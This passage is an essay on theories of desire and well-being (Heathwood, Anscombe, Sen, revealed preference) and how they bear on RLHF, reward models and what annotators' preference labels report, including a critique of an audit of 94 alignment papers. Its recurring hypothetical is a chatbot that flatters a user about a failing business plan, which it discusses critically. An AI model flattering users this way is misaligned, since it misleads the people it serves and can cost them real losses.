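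Railton's point is the strongest of these, but it supports less than it first seems to. It requires a connection between a person's good and what attracts him, but does not settle which explains the other. Aquinas also thought that the good attracts people, and held that it attracts them because it is good. Railton's full statement requires only that the person would find the thing attractive "if he were rational and aware", so some things could be good for him that do not attract him as he is. Finally, his point concerns only well-being. Nobody would call it alienating to suppose that an honest answer is good in some way that does not engage the person who receives it.

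### Radios, pies and addictions

Warren Quinn used a simple example to argue against the idea that desires give people reasons. He imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music, the news, or anything else. Quinn can't see how this state gives him any reason to turn on a radio, even when doing so has no downside.

*Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) connects reasons to well-being with the premise that if something would benefit a person, he has some reason to pursue it. Quinn's man has no reason to turn on radios, so turning them on doesn't benefit him, even though he satisfies a desire each time. The weakest premise is that the man's state *is* a desire. Denying it seems the natural reply for a desire theorist, but he must then say what a desire involves besides a disposition to act.

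Desires that harm people pose a different problem. Heathwood gives the example of someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Many philosophers respond by counting only what the person would want if he knew the facts. Heathwood prefers to count the person's actual desires and to distinguish what is good in itself from what is good on the whole. Satisfying the desire for pie is good for him in itself, but eating the pie is bad for him on the whole because it frustrates many other desires, such as his desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike. The same reasoning applies to the flattered user who later loses his savings.

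Heathwood (2005), in *The problem of defective desires*, extends this defence to seven kinds of suspect desire, including irrational, base and pointless ones. He argues that each is either not really defective or defective in a way the theory can explain. The defence is quite convincing for the pie, but less so when no later frustration follows. John Rawls imagined a talented man whose only aim is to count blades of grass, and who may do so contentedly until he dies. A desire theorist can insist that this life is good for him, and that anyone who thinks it a waste is judging it by some standard other than his well-being. That seems tolerable for the grass-counter but is harder to accept for a person who enjoys torturing kittens. It is harder still on Perry's theory, which implies that the torture itself has *some* value, however heavily the kittens' interests outweigh it.

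Heathwood's treatment of the pie also assumes that we can add up satisfied desires over a life. Derek Parfit designed a case against doing so. In it, he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which he will always supply. Neither the desire nor the injection will feel pleasant or painful. Your total goes up because you satisfy a strong new desire each day, but few people would think the drug had benefited you.

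Parfit's own solution was to look at which life, as a whole, a person would prefer. This avoids the wrong verdict about the drug but fails in another of Heathwood's cases, where you divert a runaway trolley away from five strangers and onto yourself. You get the outcome you most preferred, but it is plainly not the best one for you. Adding up desires gives a sensible verdict about the trolley, because you lose all the satisfactions you would have had by living, but it gets the drug case wrong.

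### Choosing a thing and being attracted to it

Heathwood thinks both cases look hard because "desire" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, to desire something is to be disposed to try to get it. People want, in this sense, to do everything they do voluntarily, and how much they want something depends only on what they would choose it over. In the other sense, to desire something is to be genuinely attracted to it. The person finds it appealing, is at least a little enthusiastic about it, and tends to view the prospect of it with pleasure.

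He borrows an illustration from Justin Gosling. A man who has worked all morning is longing to go for a walk when a note arrives from an acquaintance in deep depression, and he reluctantly goes to visit the acquaintance instead. The man will say he didn't want to make the visit at all. An observer will say he must have wanted to make it more than he wanted the walk, since he was free to choose. Both are right, but they are using "want" in different senses.

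On Heathwood's theory, only attraction counts towards well-being. Quinn's man gains nothing from the radios because nothing about them appeals to him, and Parfit's addict gains nothing from his daily injections for the same reason. The theory also explains why a smoker who resists his cravings for a month has a bad month, even though he gets what he would choose at every moment, which is not to smoke.

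The distinction matters for any method that relies only on choices. In a case adapted from Fred Feldman, Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she hears a visitor remark how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees that she wouldn't want that. Measured by what she would choose or pay, this is one of her strongest desires that day, and it is fully satisfied. But overhearing the remark hasn't made her day any better. Satisfying a desire may therefore bring no benefit, even when the desire is very strong as measured by choice.

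Suppose that three annotators pick the frank answer to the business question. One enjoys plain speaking. Another finds the flattering answer far more appealing, but her instructions tell her to reward honesty. The third picks whichever answer is on the left. If Heathwood is right, only the first annotator's label expresses the kind of desire whose satisfaction benefits anyone. But the three labels are identical, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the annotators, because their choices don't reveal their reasons. Heathwood notes that economists have favoured the behavioural sense of desire partly because choices are easy to measure, and he replies that this is no evidence that the theory is true.

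Heathwood's proposal is harder to apply to many real addicts than to Parfit's. Parfit stipulated that his addict's desire feels neither pleasant nor painful, but many real addicts surely find the prospect of the drug intensely appealing. Heathwood cites the psychologist Kent Berridge, who argues that the brain can produce "wanting" without "liking" and that this helps explain addiction. That supports the claim that some addictive desires involve no attraction. But when a craving does involve attraction, Heathwood's theory counts satisfying it as a benefit, and he would have to appeal to the harm this does to the addict's other desires.

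Attraction is also not obviously the better guide when the question is what is good rather than who benefits. Heathwood discusses someone who gives a friend the last slice of pizza while secretly wanting it badly, and concludes that the giver acted against his own interest. That seems correct, but the giver may still have done the better thing. Similarly, an annotator who picks the frank answer against her own taste reveals little about what she would enjoy, but she may be reporting a sound judgement about how a chatbot should treat people. A developer who filtered out such reluctant choices would measure more purely what appeals to annotators, but might lose the best evidence of what they think is right.

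### Wanting a thing as good

Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in *Intention* (1957) that the "primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", but she thought that wanting involves more than this behaviour. If a man says he wants a saucer of mud, we will ask him what for. He might want it for an experiment, or like its rich smell. If he insists that he wants it for nothing and sees nothing desirable in it, we can't make sense of what he says. Anscombe concluded that good is the object of wanting as truth is the object of judgement. People want bad things, just as they judge false things to be true, but they want them under some description that makes them look good. Philosophers now call this view the guise of the good, and Aquinas held a similar one.

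If the thesis is right, Quinn's man doesn't really want to turn on radios. The thesis would also support reading annotators' labels as evidence about value, because any choice that came from a desire would reflect an opinion about what is good, and opinions can be evidence even when many are wrong.

Michael Stocker attacked the thesis in *Desiring the Bad* (1979). He pointed out that people who are exhausted, ill or in despair may see clearly that something is good without wanting it. Anscombe could accept this, because her claim that people see what they want as good doesn't imply that they want everything they see as good. It is harder for her to accept Stocker's other examples, in which people want to hurt someone, sometimes themselves, precisely because it will hurt.

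Anscombe had considered an extreme case of this, the Satan of *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil, be thou my good." She would ask him what is good about evil, and she thought he could answer that it keeps his will free and unsubmissive. David Velleman objected in *The Guise of the Good* (1992) that Anscombe's Satan is rather tame, because he is still trying to get values right and has only reached an unusual conclusion about them. Velleman thought a real rebel would want evil without approving of it in any respect.

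Velleman's main argument contrasts desire with belief. To believe something is to regard it as true, so a false belief fails by its own standard. To desire something is to regard it as something to bring about, which Velleman argues falls short of judging that it *ought* to come about. A desire for something impossible is faulty in much the way a false belief is, but a desire for something worthless may have nothing wrong with it as a desire. He adds that young children want things long before they have any concept of something being worth wanting.

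A defender can reply that things may look good to a child who has no concept of goodness, just as they may look far away to a child who can't measure distance. The reply is reasonable, but if anything that attracts a person counts as looking good to him, the thesis is open to the same objection as Aquinas's formula, that it is only a rule about words. Looking good would then be no more evidence of value than the attraction was.

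The thesis is most plausible for choices that people make for reasons. This fits quite well with Wayne Davis's distinction, which Heathwood reports, between "appetitive" desires, whose objects appeal to us, and "volitive" ones, which rest on reasons and respond to our judgements of value. An annotator who writes a paragraph defending her choice has probably formed some view of what makes an answer good. The contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds over each pair, and may have made some of those choices without forming such a view.

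### Lists of goods and how anyone could know them

Those who reject desire theories often hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit called this the objective-list theory and suggested that the list might include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and being aware of true beauty. The theory gives intuitive answers in most of the cases above. Counting grass and taking a pointless drug add nothing to a life because neither is on the list. The theory also explains what has gone wrong when someone who can't get what he wants learns to want only what he can get. His desires are now satisfied, but he has few of the things that are good for him.

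It is unclear how anyone could know what belongs on the list. Moore imagined a thing existing quite alone and asked whether its existence would be good. He concluded that the greatest goods by far are personal affection and the enjoyment of beautiful things, though an unsympathetic reader might think this reflects the tastes of his circle of friends. Careful thinkers also disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill was committed to valuing knowledge only for what it leads to, while Moore valued it for itself.

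Objectivists can point out that people nearly everywhere prize friendship and knowledge. They are then using desire as evidence of what is desirable, as Mill did in his second step, though not as the sole evidence. Heathwood can accept the observation and say that friendship is good for nearly everyone because nearly everyone wants it. Objectivists will answer that people want friendship because it is good for them, and Heathwood acknowledges that it seems this way when we think about our own interests. Surveys of what people want can't settle this Euthyphro question, since both sides expect the same results. They disagree about a person who truly has no interest in friendship. Desire theorists judge that he would gain nothing from it, objectivists judge that he is missing something, and neither side has an independent way to check.

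Some philosophers agree with Moore about the word "desirable" but still link goodness to desire. According to their fitting-attitude account, to be good just is to be something that people ought to desire, or would be correct to desire. This explains why goodness and desire go together so often without implying that every desire is right. But applying the account requires knowing whose desires are relevant and which are correct, so it does little to solve the problem of how we know what is good.

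A list also needs weights. The encyclopedia gives the example of Rodin and Mozart. Many people would say that neither was the better artist and that they weren't exactly equal. The difference between sculpture and music doesn't seem to explain this, since Rodin was clearly a better artist than Salieri, who was also a composer. So it may be impossible to rank some pairs even when similar pairs can be ranked. The encyclopedia cautions that what is true of artists may not be true of outcomes. If it is true of answers to a prompt, where honesty might compete with kindness, then a reward model will misrepresent some pairs however good its training data, because it gives every answer a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

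### Wentworth on values and goodness

In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, a 2025 post on the web forum LessWrong, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people find out what they value by imagining things and noticing which feel "yummy", meaning that they produce a sense of yearning. His own examples include a great night of dancing and a mathematical framework for understanding the internal structure of minds. He takes goodness to be roughly whatever people tell one another they *should* value. Children learn it from parents, teachers and books, and Wentworth suspects that some of it, such as respect for elders, has survived because it makes children easier to manage.

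Wentworth says people should keep the parts of goodness that serve their values in the long run and drop the rest. He doesn't recommend simply doing what feels good. He describes a man called Albert who discards everything he learned about goodness and ends up broke, in prison or shut out of any community that depends on trust.

Wentworth's "yumminess" is close to what Heathwood calls genuine attraction, but Wentworth uses it to measure a person's *values* rather than their well-being. Several readers thought this a mistake. One replied that "desires" would be a better word for what Wentworth describes. Another said that helping sick friends is one of his considered values, yet the thought of driving over with their groceries mostly annoys him. A third compared a heroin addict with a gay man in a society that condemns both. Wentworth's scheme seems to describe the two men the same way, since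 each is strongly attracted to something that those around him call bad. The reader saw a crucial difference in what each man wants to want, and claimed that the addict who wishes he didn't want heroin is right about himself, while the gay man who wishes he weren't gay is wrong.

The hardest question for Wentworth was about a sadist who loves torturing animals but has learned from everyone around him that it is wrong. Wentworth answered that the sadist would still have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping his friends. But in a world where basically all humans enjoyed torturing animals, he said, those people *should*, according to their own values, torture lots of them. He added that people resist this conclusion mainly because they want their own values to be the one true universal good. That may explain why some people resist it, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Someone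 who believes that value doesn't depend on desire will say that the animals' suffering would be just as bad in that world, and the post contains no argument against this view.

Another respondent recommended Railton's 1986 paper *Moral Realism* and Quinn's *Putting Rationality in Its Place*. He agreed that values and goodness must differ, since otherwise we couldn't ask whether we want what is good. But he doubted that desire always comes with a feeling. For example, he cares a great deal about having a room to sleep in but feels almost nothing when he thinks about it. If he is right, people feel little or no attraction to some of the things they want most, and Heathwood's test may also be too narrow.

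He also objected that Wentworth had confused what is good with what people say is good. A society's norms about art, for example, can be wrong about which paintings are good. Wentworth's two categories, what people feel drawn to and what they tell each other to value, therefore leave out value that doesn't depend on desire. An annotator's label could easily reflect either category. She may pick the flattering answer because she likes it, or the frank one because her instructions call for honesty, and neither choice requires her to consider which answer is better.

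## Revealed preference and how it entered AI alignment

In the behavioural sense of "desire", to want a thing is to be disposed to choose it. This idea owes much of its standing to economics. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed describing what people buy without making claims about their mental states, an approach later called revealed preference. Much AI alignment research shares its central idea that a person's choices can be summarised by assigning a number to each option.

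### Consistency in place of utility

Nineteenth-century economists explained choices by utility, which many of them took to be an amount of pleasure or satisfaction. Their successors gradually dropped the parts of this idea they couldn't measure. By the 1930s, the most advanced theory used only indifference curves, which join combinations of goods that a consumer likes equally. Samuelson thought this theory still contained traces of utility. He argued that if economists can't observe utility by introspection, many people will say they can't observe indifference that way either. He also thought that once economists stopped treating utility as a psychological idea, any explanation of behaviour based on it was circular. For example, economists would say that a woman buys coffee because it gives her more utility than tea, but their evidence for this would be that she buys coffee.

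Samuelson started from purchases. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes this as reversing the order of older models, in which people have preferences and their choices follow from them. In revealed preference theory, the choices come first and a preference ordering is only a formal way of representing them.

The condition Samuelson placed on choices is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a consumer buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded a different one, then she never buys the second bundle when she could afford the first. In symbols, suppose she buys x at prices p and y at prices p′. Then

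if p·x ≥ p·y, then p′·x > p′·y

where p·x is the cost of bundle x at prices p. For example, suppose a woman spends $10 on drinks for her office on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the prices change overnight.

| | 4 coffees and 2 teas | 2 coffees and 4 teas |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: coffee $2, tea $1 | $10 (she buys this) | $8 |
| Tuesday: coffee $1, tea $2 | $8 | $10 (she buys this) |

On Monday she could have afforded Tuesday's bundle and had $2 left, and on Tuesday she could have afforded Monday's. She has "revealed" a preference for each bundle over the other, which violates the axiom. No fixed ranking of the two bundles would place the one she bought higher on both days.

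The violation doesn't show what went wrong, or whether anything did. She may have been careless, or judged quality by price, or had tea-drinking visitors on Tuesday. Passing the test doesn't show that someone chose well either, since a man who gambles away his wages every Friday, whatever the odds, may never violate the axiom.

With three or more goods, the weak axiom still allows a consumer to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out such cycles. When a consumer's choices satisfy it, an economist can assign a number to each bundle so that she always appears to pick the bundle with the highest number among those she can afford. Economists still call these numbers utility, but they no longer have to assume that the numbers measure pleasure or anything else in her mind.

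In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson compared this kind of description to one in physics. Describing a ball as rolling down a slope *as if* to minimise a certain quantity helps physicists predict its path, but nobody infers that the ball wants anything. On this view, saying that a shopper maximises utility is a compact way of describing her purchases, and it would be odd to ask whether the utility is good for her.

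But Samuelson was also interested in that question. According to Econlib's short biography, *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether she was better off after prices changed. If she can still afford her old bundle but buys a different one, an economist may conclude that she has gained. That conclusion assumes that whatever she chooses over the old bundle is better for her, which the axiom doesn't supply. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes revealed preference as a broad programme containing several sharply different theories. Some of the disagreement about what it can show probably comes from treating it as a single theory.

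### Sen's objections

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised the programme in several papers over twenty years. *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Sen, 1973) uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police hold two prisoners apart and invite each to confess. If both stay silent, they get two years each, and if both confess, they get ten years each. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets twenty years. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so two prisoners who act only on their own interests will both confess and serve ten years.

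Now suppose that both men follow a code against informing, and so serve two years. An economist who infers their preferences from their behaviour will conclude that each prefers silence to confession, as he might if he cared about the other man's sentence. But each may care only about his own, in which case the economist has inferred the wrong preferences. Both men are then better off, judged by their real preferences, because they acted as if they had different ones.

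In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) used the term "commitment" for acting in a way that you believe will leave you worse off than an available alternative. He distinguished it from sympathy, in which another person's suffering makes you feel worse yourself. Wanting to stop torture because hearing about it makes you ill is sympathy, and your reason is selfish. You are acting from commitment if the torture doesn't affect your own welfare but you think it wrong and are ready to do something about it.

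In one of his examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first boy complains that this was unfair. When asked which he would have picked, he says the small one. The second boy replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. By revealed preference, the second boy is right, because the first got exactly what he would have chosen. But the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of politeness, even though he wanted the large one. His annoyance makes sense only if what he would choose differs from what would benefit him.

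An economist can avoid this result by defining a person's interests so that every choice the person makes counts as pursuing them. *Rational Fools* calls this "definitional egoism", and it requires only that the person choose consistently. Sen objects that economists then use one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual behaviour. He writes that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Developers use a reward score similarly if they rely on it to predict annotators' choices, show that users benefit and decide how a chatbot should behave.

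Unlike these arguments, Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) questions the consistency conditions themselves. Sen argues that consistency can't be judged from choices alone. Suppose a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and takes nothing because he doesn't want to be greedy. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. He chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second. As a pattern of choices, this is as inconsistent as the office drinks, but the guest has followed the same rule throughout, which is to take an apple unless it is the last. An observer can see that he is consistent only by knowing this rule, which is external to the choices.

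People can also learn something from the options they are offered. In another of Sen's cases, you would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea at his house rather than go home. If he offers you a choice of tea or cocaine, you go home. You like tea as much as before, but the offer of cocaine has changed your opinion of him.

Both kinds of effect could easily occur when people compare a chatbot's answers. An answer that cites a court case may look impressive until another answer on the screen mentions that the case doesn't exist. When developers split a ranking into pairs for training, as Ouyang and colleagues did, the pairs don't record which other answers the annotator had seen. This matters little if she would have judged the two answers the same way without seeing the others, but the training procedure can't check whether she would have.

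Defenders of the standard theory can describe the options more finely. They can say the guest has never faced the same choice twice, because "taking the last apple" is a different option from "taking one of two apples". This makes him consistent, and it is surely part of the right description of what he is doing. But if every change of menu is allowed to create new options, no pattern of choices can violate the axioms, because the same pair of options never appears twice. To keep the theory from becoming empty, someone has to decide which differences matter to the person, and that requires knowing something about his reasons.

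### Choices depend on beliefs

Sen's examples involve people who know what they are choosing. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices don't reveal preferences by themselves, even when politeness, loyalty and moral commitment play no part, because choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. If his choice revealed his preference between the options he actually had, it would show that he preferred death to a life with Juliet. He didn't, and he would have chosen differently had he known she was only asleep.

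The economist Timur Kuran makes a similar point about politics in *Private and Public Preferences* (1990). A man who joins a riot against the government trivially shows that he would rather riot than not. This doesn't prove that he wants a change of government, because he may have joined only because he thought it dangerous to stay on the sidelines.

Suppose an annotator thinks the failing business plan from earlier is sound. She may pick the flattering answer because she wants users to get accurate advice and believes this answer is accurate. A developer who knew about her mistake would have good reason to discard her label, because doing so would serve the annotator's own preference for accurate advice.

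*The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* reports Sen's argument that behaviour can reveal a preference only if there is an inner state to reveal. Even then, the behaviour may not express that state and may instead serve a hidden purpose, such as concealing it. Samuelson wanted to avoid mental states, and his successors can still do so by treating "revealed preference" as a label for a pattern in behaviour. But then they can't also use the ordinary meaning of "preference" to argue that people benefit when their preferences are satisfied.

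### What the defenders claim

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer accept something close to this limit in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argue that economics aims to explain and predict choices, and that evidence about brains or feelings can't refute a theory that makes no claims about them. They also say that economics, unlike therapy, doesn't try to improve people's goals. On their account, when economists call a policy welfare-improving, they mean roughly that the people affected would choose it, not that it would make those people happier or their lives better.

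This is a good reply to critics who say that economists have the wrong theory of happiness, because on this view economists don't have one. But it works only as long as nobody reads more into the word "welfare". In a lecture on the empirical use of revealed preference, published by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, the economist Richard Blundell argues that newer methods give a powerful test of whether purchases are consistent and put tight bounds on the welfare costs of price and tax changes. These results are useful for setting taxes, but a bound on how much money would compensate smokers for a cigarette tax, judged by what they would choose, doesn't settle whether the tax is bad for them.

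Johanna Thoma's *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) offers a different defence against arguments like Hausman's. She concedes that economists need to know something about a person's mind to describe the options he is choosing between. Romeo, for instance, believes he is choosing between death and life without Juliet. But Thoma thinks economists can admit this and still treat preferences as patterns in choices among properly described options, rather than as inner states.

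Thoma's argument is probably enough to answer the charge that the programme is incoherent, and the same concession would cover the last apple.

Her argument doesn't show how to get from what people choose to what is good for them, though. If a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices, it is easy to measure, but an outcome's fitting that pattern gives little reason to think it is good for them. If a preference is instead their considered view of what is better, satisfying it more plausibly benefits them, but an observer can't infer it from their choices without knowing much more about them.

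Hausman and Michael McPherson proposed in 2009 that economists treat preferences as evidence of what is good for people. When people are choosing for their own benefit and are good judges of it, what they prefer is a decent guide to what is good for them, even if preferring it isn't what makes it good. On this evidential reading, preferences are weaker evidence when either condition fails. People often buy the same brand of coffee for years and know how it tastes, so their purchases are good evidence of which coffee suits them. Their choice of a pension or a medical treatment is weaker evidence, because they rarely make such choices and may not find out for decades whether they chose well. Many requests to chatbots are more like choosing a pension than buying coffee, since people often ask about things they don't already understand.

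Gul and Pesendorfer's defence also works less well for AI developers than for economists. An economist who correctly predicts that people will buy cigarettes hasn't recommended them. Likewise, a developer who fits a reward model to annotators' choices has so far only made predictions. But when she trains a chatbot to score higher on that reward model, she decides what it will tell people, so she needs some reason to think the answers it learns to give are good.

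### From purchases to reward functions

Computer scientists took up the problem of working backwards from behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the system looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. For example, an algorithm might take a record of a taxi driver's routes and search for the weights on time, fuel and tolls that would make those routes the best available. Samuelson's followers do much the same when they look for a utility function that fits a list of purchases.

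Real people don't always take the best route, so most of these methods assume that people are only approximately rational. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* identifies the most common assumption as Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of a choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. (It has nothing to do with the β that sets the penalty in RLHF.) At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes

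P(A) = exp(β U(A)) / (exp(β U(A)) + exp(β U(B))) = σ(β(U(A) − U(B)))

writing U for expected utility. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with β U as the reward score. The same equation therefore describes a driver choosing between two roads and an annotator choosing between two answers.

A shopper who reverses her choice violates the weak axiom, but the Boltzmann formula allows for some reversals and treats them as noise. The formula does assume that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the menu. Sen's dinner guest systematically violates this assumption. If a researcher fits the formula to the guest's choices, the guest's good manners will look like random error.

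It is less clear that the economists' theory gave rise to RLHF. Smart and colleagues write that developers who replace values with preferences rely on revealed preference theory, and that AI researchers have largely adopted its assumption without considering alternatives. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe a more complicated history in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. They note that papers on RLHF seldom mention inverse reinforcement learning, though the two problems are closely related, and attribute this mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable version of RLHF. On this evidence, RLHF shares an assumption with revealed preference theory, but its developers may not have borrowed it directly.

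Lambert and colleagues trace several other sources. *The Port-Royal Logic*, a 1662 textbook, advised people to weigh a good or evil together with its probability. Jeremy Bentham thought that pleasures and pains could be weighed against one another, and Frank Ramsey applied such ideas quantitatively in *Truth and Probability*, published in 1931. The word "reward" came from psychologists who studied how animals learn. Much of the mathematics came from control theory, where an engineer might want a machine to use as little energy as possible and can usually specify the best behaviour. According to Lambert and colleagues, a model of human preferences can't specify this.

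Lambert and colleagues give particular weight to a theorem about preferences among gambles, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Suppose a person can rank any two gambles, her rankings never run in a circle, and they meet two more technical conditions. Then each outcome can be assigned a number so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Lambert and colleagues write that, in theory, this justifies designers in building a function to represent someone's preferences. But the theorem establishes only that suitably consistent preferences can be represented by numbers. If a man's preferences meet the conditions and he wants to ruin himself, his ruin will get a high number.

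Lambert and colleagues separate the explicit assumptions of these older fields from presumptions, their term for working habits that people in RLHF rarely defend. The assumptions include the claims that any preference can be quantified and that a higher reward means better behaviour. The presumptions include the ideas that comparisons between pairs of answers are a suitable basis for modelling human values, and that one model can represent many users by combining their preferences. The claim that a higher reward means better behaviour is true almost by definition when an engineer has chosen the reward to express her goal, but it needs evidence when the reward is a guess about what annotators would pick.

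An early research agenda for reward modelling, quoted by both Smart and Lambert et al., described the approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as developers can supply enough feedback. The training code is agnostic because it will fit labels from annotators of any moral outlook, but the resulting chatbot is not, because it gives the answers that one set of annotators favoured.

The word "preference" also covers two different activities. Samuelson's shopper buys her coffee and takes it with her. An annotator reports which of two answers is better, usually under instructions, and doesn't have to use either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* classes such direct comparisons as stated preferences, which seems more accurate than calling them revealed preferences. Developers nevertheless treat them much as economists treat purchases, since they usually keep the choice and ignore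 the reasons for it. Lambert and colleagues describe how developers often reduce each comparison to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, which removes any record of how much better the annotator thought one was. Lambert recalls in his later book that the early literature sometimes called the method "reinforcement learning from human preferences". "Feedback" has now usually replaced "preferences" in the name, but most of the data still consists of comparisons.

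### The four preferentist theses

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* uses the word "preferentist" for a group of assumptions that link these ideas to the goals of alignment. It sets out four theses, in which a "principal" is a person on whose behalf an AI system acts:

1. **Rational choice theory as a description.** People act approximately so as to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
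2. **Expected utility theory as a standard.** To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
3. **Alignment with one person as preference matching.** An AI system is aligned with a person if it acts so as to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
4. **Alignment with many people as preference aggregation.** An AI system is aligned with several people if it acts so as to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences taken together.

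Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present these as a cluster of views and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. Some of the theses could be false even if others are true. The first is about how people behave, so psychologists can test it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite evidence that people systematically depart from it. For example, people choose differently when the same options are worded differently, and they often settle for an option that is good enough. The random noise in the Boltzmann formula doesn't account for errors that are consistently in one direction.

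Even if the first thesis were exactly true, the third wouldn't follow. Suppose a reward function perfectly predicted everything the user with the failing business plan would choose. It would predict that he asks for praise and enjoys it. But the conclusion that a chatbot should praise him also depends on the premise that a chatbot ought to give people what they would choose. That premise is a moral claim, which no amount of behavioural data can establish. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept the first thesis as a useful model for economics and have no opinion on the third.

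Training a reward model also doesn't commit a developer to the third or fourth thesis, because she may treat the labels as evidence of which answers are good. She is a preferentist only if she has no other way of judging the answers, so that in practice the preferences decide which ones count as good.

### An audit of 94 papers

The audit by Smart and colleagues is the most direct attempt to measure how widely alignment researchers hold such views. The reviewers collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four well-known works, and sorted them by number of citations. They discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two of five co-authors then read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it treats values as measurable and whether it treats them as fixed over time. Most questions had two possible answers, plus a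 third for unclear papers.

The reviewers found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% didn't specify which group's values they meant.

The reviewers agreed with each other much more on some questions than others. The audit's text gives an average agreement of about 85%, but the 15 rows of its table average about 70%.

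| Question | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Are values measurable? | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Preferences or principles? | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Does the paper use utility maximisation? | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Does the paper define value? | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Is its account of values thin or thick? | 52.8% | 0.24 |
| Are values static or dynamic? | 51.0% | 0.13 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It can be low when nearly all the papers get the same answer, so the modest values near the top of the table are less worrying than they look. The figures on preferences and utility maximisation are therefore better supported than the 79%. The claim that 53% of papers treat values as static has very little support, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed on this only about half the time. The figures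 on annotators also contain an error. According to the audit, 29 papers gave the number of annotators, and 77% of the papers that used human annotators did not. Both can be true only if about 126 papers used human annotators, which is more than the whole sample.

Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the 87% is unsurprising, since training from human feedback involves maximising a reward. The 82% also depends on the wording of their question, which asked reviewers to choose between "revealed preferences" and "prescribed principles". Reviewers would probably put a paper that collects comparisons under preferences whether its authors accept the constitutive or the evidential reading. The 82% is therefore good evidence about what researchers measure, but not about which reading they accept.

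Smart and colleagues go further and argue that anyone who adopts the framework of preference optimisation must at least believe that values are individual, rational, static and reducible to a single scale. This seems too strong. A utility function can represent someone who cares about friendship, justice and music if she is willing to trade them off against one another, and she need not think that they are all forms of one thing. A developer can also use a reward function as a rough tool without believing that it captures everything of value. Their criticism is more convincing as a description of research that leaves "values" undefined and tests its systems only against more preferences. Preferences then determine what counts as success, whatever the researchers believe.

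The audit also describes a tendency to replace people. Some papers used language models as annotators because human labels were slow, expensive or unreliable, and others used simulated people. In those cases no person makes a choice in Samuelson's sense. The labels record how a model compared two answers, and connecting them to human preferences requires a further argument that the model judges as people do, or as they should.

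## What an annotator's label reports

An annotator who marks one answer as better might be expressing a desire by picking the answer she would like to receive. She might instead be judging both answers by a standard, such as accuracy, or guessing which one her employer wants her to pick. Her label looks the same in each case, so the best clue to what it reports is usually what the developers asked her to do.

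### What developers have asked for

Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data. For the final evaluations they reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". They explain that using the second order in training would have required difficult design decisions, such as when a model should refuse a request. The reward model was therefore trained on labels that ranked the criteria in an order its designers didn't favour.

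Under the instructions for the final evaluations, annotators should usually rank a more truthful and harmless answer above a more helpful one. The exception is when one answer is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject isn't a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, annotators should ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. They are thus meant to judge by a standard, and to go by their own desire only when the standard doesn't settle the matter. The instructions also list bad real-world advice among the harms, so an annotator who followed them should pick the frank answer to the business question, unless she thought the plan was sound.

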